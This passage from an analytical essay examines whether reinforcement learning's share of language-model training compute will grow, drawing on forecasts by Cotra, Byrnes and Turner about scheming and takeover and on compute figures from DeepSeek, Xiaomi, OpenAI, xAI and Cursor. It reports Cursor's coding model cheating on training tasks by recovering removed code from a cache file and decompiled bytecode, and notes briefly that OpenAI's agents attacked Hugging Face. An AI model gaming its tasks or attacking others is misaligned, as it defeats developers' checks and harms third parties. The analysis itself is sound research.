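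In August 2022, a month after she posted the scenario, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had seen little evidence that this kind of training would be cheaper than she had thought, but she no longer believed that the first transformative systems would need it. AI that automated most AI research might be enough, because it would speed up later progress. Models trained on short tasks, such as writing code, might be able to automate that research without being able to learn new skills efficiently. She credited conversations with Carl Shulman, Daniel Kokotajlo and others about short-horizon training.

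The same update gave significant weight to a path to transformative AI on which developers mostly just scale up language models. Cotra thought they would most likely still use RL on that path, but with many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining, so total compute would be close to that of pretraining alone. RL's share would then stay small, and premise 3 would be true. This is consistent with her scenario, because she was weighing several possibilities and said the scenario was not the one she thought most likely. But it would be wrong to cite her as simply predicting that the share would grow.

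### Other forecasters who expected more RL

Byrnes made a firmer prediction. In the 2025 exchange about founding companies, he said he expected a much bigger shift towards RL before superintelligence. He had argued since about 2020 that learning from existing data could improve AI only up to a point and that powerful abilities would require RL, and he thought the rise of RL with verifiable rewards had begun to prove him right. However, the future AI he worries about has RL at its core in a way that language models don't, so a larger RL share in language models' training compute would confirm only part of his view.

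The 2022 scenario by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann is less committal than Cotra's. Both describe a kind of training and don't forecast how companies will divide their compute.

The same expectation appeared in a dispute over Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Turner, whose doctorate was on RL theory, argued that some well-known arguments for expecting AI to scheme provide almost no evidence. He found it implausible that developers could keep scaling up networks, apply pretraining and "light RLHF", and end up with a schemer, meaning a model that hides its real aims while pursuing them. He explicitly excluded training meant to make an AI agentic and autonomous from this claim.

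A commenter asked about that kind of training. Developers might run RL on their AIs for an extremely long time in rich environments, scoring them on outcomes, until they learned to pursue specific outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. The commenter added that many people who worried about deceptive alignment expected this to be the best way to build powerful AI. Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He was less sure that it would end in catastrophe. He and his critics disagreed less about the effects of extensive RL than the title of his post suggests, and much of their disagreement was about what happens without it.

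Nobody in the discussion had a precise definition of "light". One commenter took it to mean RLHF that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new, and was confident that a single round of preference training on fewer than 100,000 examples would qualify. The commenter accepted that a small amount of RL could in principle change a model a great deal, but didn't think this happened in practice. According to another comment, the word might no longer fit GPT-4 and Claude 3, because their training probably included quite a bit of RL on coding and similar tasks. The companies had not published the figures needed to settle this.

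### Is the reply an excuse?

Another participant complained that when he points out that existing RL systems seem harmless and unlike agents, people tell him that future algorithms will be different and more dangerous. He objected that this answer lets them ignore present evidence indefinitely. Someone else replied that the whole task in AI alignment is predicting the future, which is never exactly like the past.

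The complaint is fair if a forecaster says only that "future training will be different", because that can be repeated after every harmless model. The claim that RL's share would grow is more specific. It comes with a reason, and outsiders can sometimes estimate the share. The claim would have been wrong if developers had built models that could do a day's skilled work while RL remained at a fraction of a percent of pretraining compute. It can now be checked against figures for DeepSeek-R1 and later models.

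The prediction that the share would grow was loose because it gave no number or date. If the share stayed low, a forecaster could always say that the tasks weren't hard enough yet. Tying the prediction to what models can do mostly rules out this reply. If harder and longer tasks raise the share, it should be far above InstructGPT's by the time models can reliably finish jobs that take a person several hours.

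The forecast of a takeover is much harder to test than the claim about the share. Cotra acknowledges in the *Appendices* that she can't easily describe a realistic near-term experiment that would change her mind very much, because the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. She compares the problem, in an analogy she admits is extreme, to aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land in ten years and experiment on mice to find out whether to be afraid.

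Cotra describes one kind of result that would shift her view. Researchers would show that a pretrained model can recognise red and then reward it for approaching red objects. Before testing it, they would correctly predict that it will approach purple objects instead. If they could do this repeatedly in different domains, Cotra would have reason to think that people understand where training fails to produce the highest-scoring behaviour. Researchers might then be able to predict that a powerful model won't play the training game.

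Such experiments are not designed to vary the amount of RL. The criticism that Cotra has protected her forecast from evidence is therefore stronger against the predicted takeover than against the claim about compute.

### Learning long tasks from short ones

The share could stay low even if models learn to do very long tasks, because they might learn them mostly from short ones. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts. If a developer scores only the final result and every attempt runs to the end, the first success takes an average of 10,240 steps of generation. If the developer can score each step separately, the model needs two attempts per step on average, or 20 steps in all, which is about 500 times fewer.

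The difficulty is that a person or program has to judge a step before the outcome is known. That is easy enough when the steps are software functions with their own tests. In research, people may not find out for months whether a decision was good.

Cotra notes that Magma might break long episodes into shorter chunks to get around the limits of Alex's memory, and she adds in a footnote in the *Appendices* that this may also reduce the risk of power-seeking. This makes sense on her account, since a model that gets its final score after each chunk has less to gain by planning beyond it. A developer who trained this way might have both a low RL share and a safer model, but the model would be safer because of the shorter episodes. Returning to long episodes could undo that benefit even if the total compute stayed the same.

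Imitation could also keep RL's share of training compute small. A commenter on Turner's post argued that copying people will remain the most efficient way to add abilities until models are very close to human level. RL would then have only a small gap to close, and using less of it would probably change the model's parameters less. The argument is most persuasive for work that people have recorded in detail, such as programming, and weak for projects like the one Byrnes described, where the developer wants something nobody has done before.

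Developers can also build agents without adding any RL. Turner doubts that light RLHF will produce a schemer, but he worries that people will use "scaffolding", software that runs a model repeatedly and connects it to tools, to build agents and give them large projects. The danger would then come largely from what people told the agents to do.

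## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors: a share calculated from published figures

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is one of the few developers that have published how much compute they used to pretrain a model and for the reinforcement learning that followed. By its figures, the work on DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

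DeepSeek made two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explains that the researchers skipped the usual supervised examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

The tasks were problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model was prompted to write out its reasoning and then its answer. It received rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the correct markers, regardless of how it reasoned.

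At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. GRPO then turned each reward r into an advantage A, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages that attempt:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own edition of the paper, the run lasted 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million episodes. That is about 21 times as many episodes as InstructGPT's 256,000.

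DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised the model's accuracy to 86.7%.

The model also wrote more and more before answering, eventually hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. DeepSeek didn't reward length, but after 8,200 steps it doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about step 8,000.

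The lengthening gives the forecasters another reason for their reply that RL's share would grow. Episodes in Cotra's scenario are long because the tasks are long, but R1-Zero's episodes grew longer even though it was still solving the same kinds of problem. RL therefore used more compute per episode as the model improved.

DeepSeek also relaxed the penalty for drifting. InstructGPT's penalty compared the model with a fixed starting point, whereas DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's movement but no longer tied it to its base. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that over thousands of steps the model may need to move a long way from where it began. Byrnes's remark that the usual set-up keeps a model close to its starting point therefore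 doesn't apply to R1-Zero. The starting point was still favourable, because DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had already been trained on a large amount of written-out reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models that had found their way onto the web.

### What the five percent includes

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the supervised examples took another 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000.

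The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining the base model, 119,000 for extending the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. Epoch AI's *what went into training deepseek r1* gets the same pretraining figure by multiplying 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens by 14.8 trillion tokens. Both inputs come from DeepSeek, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not the company's records.

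Training R1 from V3 used 147,000 GPU-hours, which is 5.5% of the 2,664,000 used to pretrain V3, or 5.3% of the total for V3's entire training. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts R1's later training at about 5% of the combined compute.

DeepSeek left its trial runs out of the total. It mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips but gives no hours for them. The cost table also has no entry for the reward models it trained for R1. Trial runs can use a lot of compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts single runs in recent research on scaling RL at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and a few of those would have doubled R1's total. But developers experiment before pretraining too, so leaving out experiments doesn't necessarily make the ratio too low.

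V3 is a useful comparison because it shares R1's base model. Its fine-tuning took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of pretraining, and the R1 work took 29 times as many. The true gap was somewhat smaller, because DeepSeek used output from an R1-series model to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours do not appear to include the compute used to train that model.

### Which model the RL changed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately, as follows:

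1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It applied RL to the resulting model.
3. It had that model write solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing.
4. It went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on these 800,000 examples.
5. It applied RL again, for 1,700 steps.

Because DeepSeek returned to the base model in step 4, only the RL in step 5 acted directly on the parameters released as R1. The earlier RL influenced R1 through text that the earlier models generated. The 5.5% figure for producing R1 therefore includes RL on those earlier models. The RL on R1 itself took less than 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of pretraining. For R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL throughout, the figure is 3.8%.

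The last stage still changed R1 considerably. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another AI model judges the quality of replies, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. This is further evidence against a broad reading of premise 2 (that a small share can't change dispositions much), because a stage that used at most 1.5% of pretraining's GPU-hours had a large effect on how the model answered people.

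DeepSeek used scores from preference models only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps. When it used them for longer, the model learned to exploit flaws in the scores, and in one run the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so more compute would not have helped. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit, and DeepSeek could train R1-Zero with one for 10,400 steps. RL's share grew, then, partly because developers found rewards that remained useful through longer training.

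### R1-Zero's share in operations

The shares for InstructGPT (under 2%) and R1 (5%) are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted operations, DeepSeek counted GPU-hours, and the InstructGPT episodes alone took at most about 0.2% of pretraining compute.

DeepSeek's settings allow a rough estimate for R1-Zero in operations. If its 5.3 million attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, near the top of the range DeepSeek describes, it generated 43 billion tokens. At the standard rates, the RL-to-pretraining ratio is

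(8 × 4.3 × 10¹⁰) / (6 × 1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 0.4%

If every attempt had run to the maximum length, the ratio would have been 1.9%. The formula omits the extra computation that very long texts require, so the true figures would be higher. Measured in operations, R1-Zero's share was still probably only a few times that of InstructGPT's episodes.

The absolute amount of RL grew far more than the ratio did, because the number of pretraining tokens also grew about fiftyfold. InstructGPT's replies came to at most 256 million tokens, so on the same assumption R1-Zero generated over 150 times as many. Someone who thinks dispositions depend on the absolute amount of RL should regard R1-Zero as a much bigger departure from InstructGPT than the ratio suggests.

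### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, gives a higher figure, putting the post-training budget at more than 10% of "the pre-training cost". If that cost is the 2.664 million GPU-hours used to pretrain V3, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times the total for R1. The budget also covers supervised fine-tuning, so RL's own share could be lower.

The tasks had changed as the forecasters expected. Besides mathematics and programming, DeepSeek trained the model to search for information and write software as an agent, using more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts. DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each field by large-scale RL. These specialists then generated training examples for the final model, which went through thousands of further steps of RL. Here too, part of the RL compute was used to train the specialists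 rather than the model DeepSeek released.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes this division further. DeepSeek again trains specialists by supervised fine-tuning and then RL, but it combines them by distilling them into one model. This model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would give each token. DeepSeek describes using RL only on the specialists. It's unclear whether the distillation should also count as RL, since the model learns from its own output, as in RL, but from other models' probabilities rather than a score.

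DeepSeek's introduction to V4 has no figure comparable to V3.2's 10%. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3's pretraining. RL compute would have had to triple to keep the same ratio to pretraining compute.

### Xiaomi and a smaller developer

The electronics company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026. 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) reported that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team and previously worked at DeepSeek, called its RL run probably the largest single one so far among open models. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but Xiaomi also published the run's cost. According to TuttoAndroid's *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the run took 30 steps, about 750,000 episodes and less than six days,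 and cost $2.62 million for the Pro model.

The cost of pretraining has to be estimated. Xiaomi's model card for the previous version, *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, lists 27 trillion pretraining tokens and 42 billion active parameters. V2.6-Pro has the same number of parameters, so it may well use the same base model. If it does, its pretraining took about 2.1 times as many operations as V3's. At V3's efficiency and DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would have cost about $11 million, and the RL run would have cost 24% as much. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also leaves out any RL that V2.6-Pro inherited, since V2.5-Pro had already been through what Xiaomi describes as large-scale agentic RL.

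The cost per episode is more certain. Xiaomi spent about $3.50 per episode if all 750,000 belong to the Pro model, and more if the figure also covers the smaller Flash model. R1-Zero's episodes cost about 4 cents each. The models activate similar numbers of parameters, and differences in chip prices could hardly explain a ninetyfold gap, so most of it probably comes from longer or more demanding episodes. Xiaomi ran a seventh as many episodes as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero but spent 13 times as much on them.

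Some developers still use very little RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages. Its developers continued pretraining an existing model for about 35,000 GPU-hours, then used 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for RL. The RL run took 2.2% as many GPU-hours as the continued pretraining, and the percentage would be lower if the original pretraining were included.

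| Model | Training after pretraining | Pretraining | Ratio | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 64.9, mostly pretraining text | 3,640 | 1.8% | Petaflop/s-days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 5,000, all fine-tuning | 2.664 million | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000, including R1-Zero and data creation | 2.664 million | 5.5% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All fine-tuning, including specialists | Amount not stated | Over 10% | "Cost" |
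| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | $2.62 million, one RL run | About $11 million (estimate) | About 24% | Dollars |
| Indian-language model (2026) | 763, RL only | About 35,000, continued pretraining only | 2.2% | GPU-hours |

### How far the figures support premises 1 and 3

Premise 1, that RL takes a small share of training compute, holds for all of these models in the sense that RL used much less compute than pretraining. It is weakest for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, where RL used a quarter as much compute as pretraining. That is no longer negligible, and another fourfold increase would make the two equal.

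The figures count against premise 3, the prediction that the share will stay small. DeepSeek's ratio rose from 0.2% to more than 10% in a year. The first figure leaves out help from an R1-series model and the second includes supervised fine-tuning, but neither is likely to account for a fiftyfold difference. The forecasters' explanation also fits, since DeepSeek and Xiaomi moved to harder and more varied tasks, and Xiaomi used far more compute for each episode. Still, a rising share can level off, and none of these figures shows that RL must overtake pretraining.

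The highest shares may also be in closed models rather than open-weight ones. DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that open models had fallen behind closed ones on difficult tasks partly because their developers spent too little compute after pretraining. If so, the developers of the most capable systems, which matter most to the forecasts, were probably already spending a larger share on RL.

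## OpenAI, xAI and Cursor: reports of reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining

Three developers of closed models have made public claims about how much RL they use. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase from one model to the next. The AI company xAI said it had run RL "at pretraining scale", and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, said its later training used more compute than pretraining. None of them published the underlying amounts, so their claims need more interpretation than DeepSeek's GPU-hours.

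### OpenAI's o3: ten times an unknown amount

OpenAI used RL to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to think at length before answering. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Here "training compute" refers to RL, and "inference-time reasoning" refers to how long o3 thinks when answering. OpenAI did not say how much RL compute it used for either model or how that compared with pretraining.

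At the launch, OpenAI also showed a chart plotting AIME mathematics competition scores against compute, but the presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered. In a 2025 article on how far reasoning models can scale, Epoch AI concluded that the axis most likely showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which would be very unlikely if that compute covered all its training.

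A tenfold increase in RL compute could leave RL's share of training compute small or large, depending on where it started. If o1's RL compute was 0.5% of its pretraining compute, o3's was 5%, and if o1's was 10%, o3 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Both examples assume that the two models had the same pretraining. That may be true, since Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model.

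Epoch AI started from DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. Its researcher Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and two trillion generated tokens, or about 20% of the compute for pretraining. By DeepSeek's own later figures, the share was 5.5% in GPU-hours, and its settings for R1-Zero imply about 0.4% in operations. Erdil's estimate was therefore probably more than ten times too high in operations. DeepSeek had disclosed far more about its methods than OpenAI had, so outside estimates for closed models could easily be as wrong.

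Test scores don't show how much RL a model received either. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, but its RL took less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model. Epoch AI put the figure below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which also scored well. Both models were first trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models, so they benefited from RL that isn't counted in these figures.

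### Grok 4: equal bars without units

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. In the announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company said it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs for RL "at pretraining scale". The run took over ten times as much compute as xAI had used previously. xAI also said that it had made training six times as compute-efficient and had extended its checkable tasks from mostly mathematics and code to many more fields.

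A chart in the launch presentation showed roughly equal amounts of compute for pretraining and RL. A month earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that AI companies generally spent little on RL, especially compared with pretraining.

The written announcement doesn't give the ratio, or any amount in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. "At pretraining scale" could mean xAI used as many chips as in pretraining, perhaps for less time. If the equal bars represent GPU-hours, the ratio measured in operations would be lower, perhaps 0.4 or less.

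Remarks by xAI's executives make the claim harder to interpret. R&D World reported Elon Musk as saying that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But an observer noted that the presentation's opening slide showed equal pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that Grok 4's RL used ten times the compute of Grok 3's. If pretraining counts as 1, RL rose from 0.1 to 1 and the total rose from 1.1 to 2. The total therefore less than doubled, so Musk's second tenfold increase makes sense only as a claim about RL.

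Another xAI co-founder, Jimmy Ba, said the company had used ten times more RL compute than had gone into any rival model. He can't have known this from published figures, because xAI's main rivals hadn't released any.

### Cursor: more compute after pretraining than before

Cursor has made the strongest claim. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) describes a coding agent made by "scaling reinforcement learning 20x further on the same pretrained model". Cursor also reported that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Post-training loosely means everything a developer does after pretraining. If nearly all of it was RL, the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute was above 1 for Composer 1.5 and perhaps a twentieth of that for Composer 1, released a few months earlier.

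However, Cursor did not name the base model or the unit, and post-training can include a lot besides RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the training stages of Cursor's next model. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued pretraining it on a large body of text, mostly code. It then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks before starting RL. Counting all of this as post-training would overstate RL's share.

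The same problem affects the figure for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026 and built on the same Kimi model. Cursor says that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for Moonshot's training, but it has not said how it divided the 85%. RL took more compute than Moonshot's training if it made up more than about 18% of Cursor's share (15/85). To match Moonshot's training and Cursor's continued pretraining combined, RL would have needed half of the total compute, or about 59% of Cursor's share (50/85).

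Cursor's account of training Composer 2.5 fits the forecasters' explanation of why the share would grow. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model improved during RL until it got most of the training problems right, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild the feature so that the program's tests pass. Episodes can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

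Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with users and releases improved versions several times a day. Similarly, in Cotra's scenario, Magma keeps training Alex on its work after deployment.

Longer training on artificial tasks also led Composer to cheat. In one case it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the code removed for the task. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools. Ngo and colleagues expected imperfect scoring to lead to this kind of behavior, but a model that cheats on a programming task need not have any goal beyond the task.

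Cursor may be a poor guide to general-purpose systems. Programming has many tasks that a program can check, and Cursor wanted a specialized model, so it had less reason to spend on broad pretraining. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Because the new model needs its own pretraining, RL's share of compute could fall even if Cursor uses more RL than before.

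### Epoch AI's forecast for 2026

In its 2025 article, written after o3's release, Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reasoning RL kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, because a company can't use more compute for RL than it has for all its training.

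Epoch AI put the compute used for R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and that of the largest training runs at over 10²⁶, a gap of roughly 170 times. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. If total compute grows fourfold over the same year, RL gains on it by a factor of 250, which would close the gap in about 11 months.

The overestimate for R1 matters far less here than the growth rate. At 0.4% of V3's pretraining compute, R1-Zero's RL took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the gap was nearly 8,000-fold. Closing it at the same rate would take about 19 months from R1's release in January 2025, or until late summer 2026. If RL had grown only tenfold a year, even the gap of 170-fold would have taken more than five years to close.

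In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, but that they were working to raise this quickly to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars.

If xAI's chart and Cursor's statement are accurate, those two companies were using as much compute for later training as for pretraining by the time Epoch AI expected. But the forecast was about the industry's largest training runs, and Composer 1.5 was probably not one of them. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the forecast came true for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

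### Estimates for closed models in 2026

None of OpenAI, xAI and Cursor appears to have published the share of training compute spent on RL for a model released in 2026. Public information does little to narrow the informal guesses, which range from about 20% to over 50% of combined pretraining and RL compute, or an RL-to-pretraining ratio of 0.25 to above 1.

Kourabi and Patel give lower estimates for some developers. They think Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining when the model came out in 2025. Google used more for Gemini 3, but Kourabi and Patel still consider the amount small compared with what other leading companies use. They put Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%. If they are right about Google, a developer could build a leading model in 2025 with only a small share of its training compute going to RL.

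Much of the other evidence is not about compute. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL, but this describes contracts for human labour. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, slides for a talk dated November 2026, compares the resources needed for post-training at the frontier with how pretraining looked at the start of 2023. He is concerned that outside researchers can no longer afford it, which could be true whether or not RL had caught up with pretraining.

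Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its latest flagship model on more than 100,000 GPUs, in its largest training run ever, but does not give the split between pretraining and RL.

RL runs have nevertheless become major projects that OpenAI plans and announces separately. In August 2026, after an incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" while it tested its safeguards. It had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. These announcements don't establish RL's share of training compute, since a run can be large enough to need its own safety conditions and still be small next to pretraining.

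### Toby Ord's case that growth will become expensive

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that RL can keep growing as it did from o1 to o3. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it.

Ord starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME scores against RL compute and inference compute. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Since the RL line is roughly half as steep, Ord concludes that RL compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He finds a similar pattern in the training curve for o3 and in comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5.

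The figure of 10,000 depends on how one reads the graphs. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point rise would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,300 times the compute. Treating the slope as exactly half gives 10,000.

Longer episodes may explain part of the difference. R1-Zero's episodes grew longer during training. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. This alone would halve the slope on such a graph. A developer could partly avoid the problem by discouraging needless length, as Cursor does by subtracting a penalty from Composer's reward.

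Poor returns from RL hardly mattered while it used little compute. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes total training compute, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| RL-to-pretraining ratio | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 9% |
| From 0.1 to 1 | From 1.1 to 2 | 82% |
| From 1 to 10 | From 2 to 11 | 450% |

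If OpenAI was in the first row when it moved from o1 to o3, it could increase RL tenfold at little extra cost. A company in the last row has to multiply its training budget by 5.5 for the same increase. Ord therefore expects companies to rely more on inference, which lets a model think for longer but adds to the cost of each use.

Epoch AI replies that the evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the graphs contain few data points, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Better algorithms can also change the slope of these trends. In one study, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, though at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and Epoch AI thinks better training tasks have probably improved the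 returns since then.

Epoch AI accepts that much of RL's benefit comes from longer thinking, but points out that RL also lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. A company that wants an agent for those tasks can't replace the RL with more thinking time.

Ord's argument also supports premise 3 less than it may seem to. He expects further growth in RL compute to become expensive once it roughly matches pretraining compute. If RL stopped growing there, it would still account for about half of the combined compute.

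### Why more efficient RL could raise or lower the share

More efficient RL methods lower RL's share of training compute if the developer has a fixed target. If a company only wants to match an existing model and its RL becomes six times as efficient, it needs a sixth of the RL compute. A company competing to build the best model will probably spend at least some of the saving on further training, and may spend more on RL than before because each dollar buys more improvement.

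In an episode with hundreds of tool calls, one mistaken call barely affects the final score. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to match the changed probabilities without the hint. The model learns more from each long episode, so it needs fewer episodes to reach a given level of performance. But long episodes also become a better use of money, which gives Cursor a reason to run more of them.

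A simple model separates two kinds of efficiency. Suppose that performance depends on pretraining compute P and RL compute R as

performance = a × log P + b × log R

and that the developer has a fixed budget for P + R. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other makes no difference, so a/P = b/R. This gives

R / P = b / a

If RL becomes six times as efficient at every scale, log R becomes log 6R, which is log R plus a constant. Performance improves but the best ratio stays the same. A method that makes the RL curve steeper increases b, which raises the best ratio.

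Ord has also estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute once produced. A millionfold is six tenfold increases and a hundredfold is two, so each tenfold increase in RL compute yields a third as much as one in pretraining (b/a = 1/3). Even on this pessimistic estimate, RL's share of the combined compute is 25% under the simple model. If RL's slope, b, were twice as large, its share would be 40%.

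These percentages are only illustrations. Real curves bend, and the formula assumes that pretraining and RL add to the same kind of performance, although models also learn things from each that they can't learn from the other. The formula also omits inference, which Ord argues competes for the same money.

The supply of tasks may limit RL more than the returns on compute do. The 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that a checkable task is useful for RL only if many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel. A thousand agents can each have an identical copy of a program to repair, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can train on imitation websites instead. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A few hundred sites would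 cost several million dollars, which a large developer can afford, but someone still has to build each one. If companies run short of good tasks, extra RL compute will add little, and RL's share of training compute may stop rising.

### How much of premise 3 remains

Premise 3 (that the share will stay small) is already doubtful for coding agents, given Cursor's figures. The forecasts are about agents that carry out long tasks, and Composer is closer to those than a chatbot is.

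The evidence is weaker for the most capable general models. xAI had a commercial reason to advertise the scale of its training, and o1's ratio of RL to pretraining compute is unknown. But even if that ratio was no higher than the roughly 0.2% for InstructGPT's episodes, a tenfold increase on the same base would have brought o3 to 2%, and OpenAI continued to scale up RL after o3.

Defenders of the premise can cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the estimate of under 5% is right. They can also argue that pretraining will grow again. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held back its pretraining, and a much larger base model would reduce RL's share at first. But a developer that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining would have to increase pretraining fiftyfold, without increasing RL, to bring the ratio back down to 2%.

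## Counting information instead of compute: Toby Ord and Steven Byrnes

If xAI and Cursor described their training accurately, premise 1 (that RL takes a small share of training compute) no longer holds for every developer. A newer version of the objection replaces that premise with the claim that RL teaches a model very little per unit of compute. If so, a company could spend half its training compute on RL and still produce a model that learned almost everything in pretraining.

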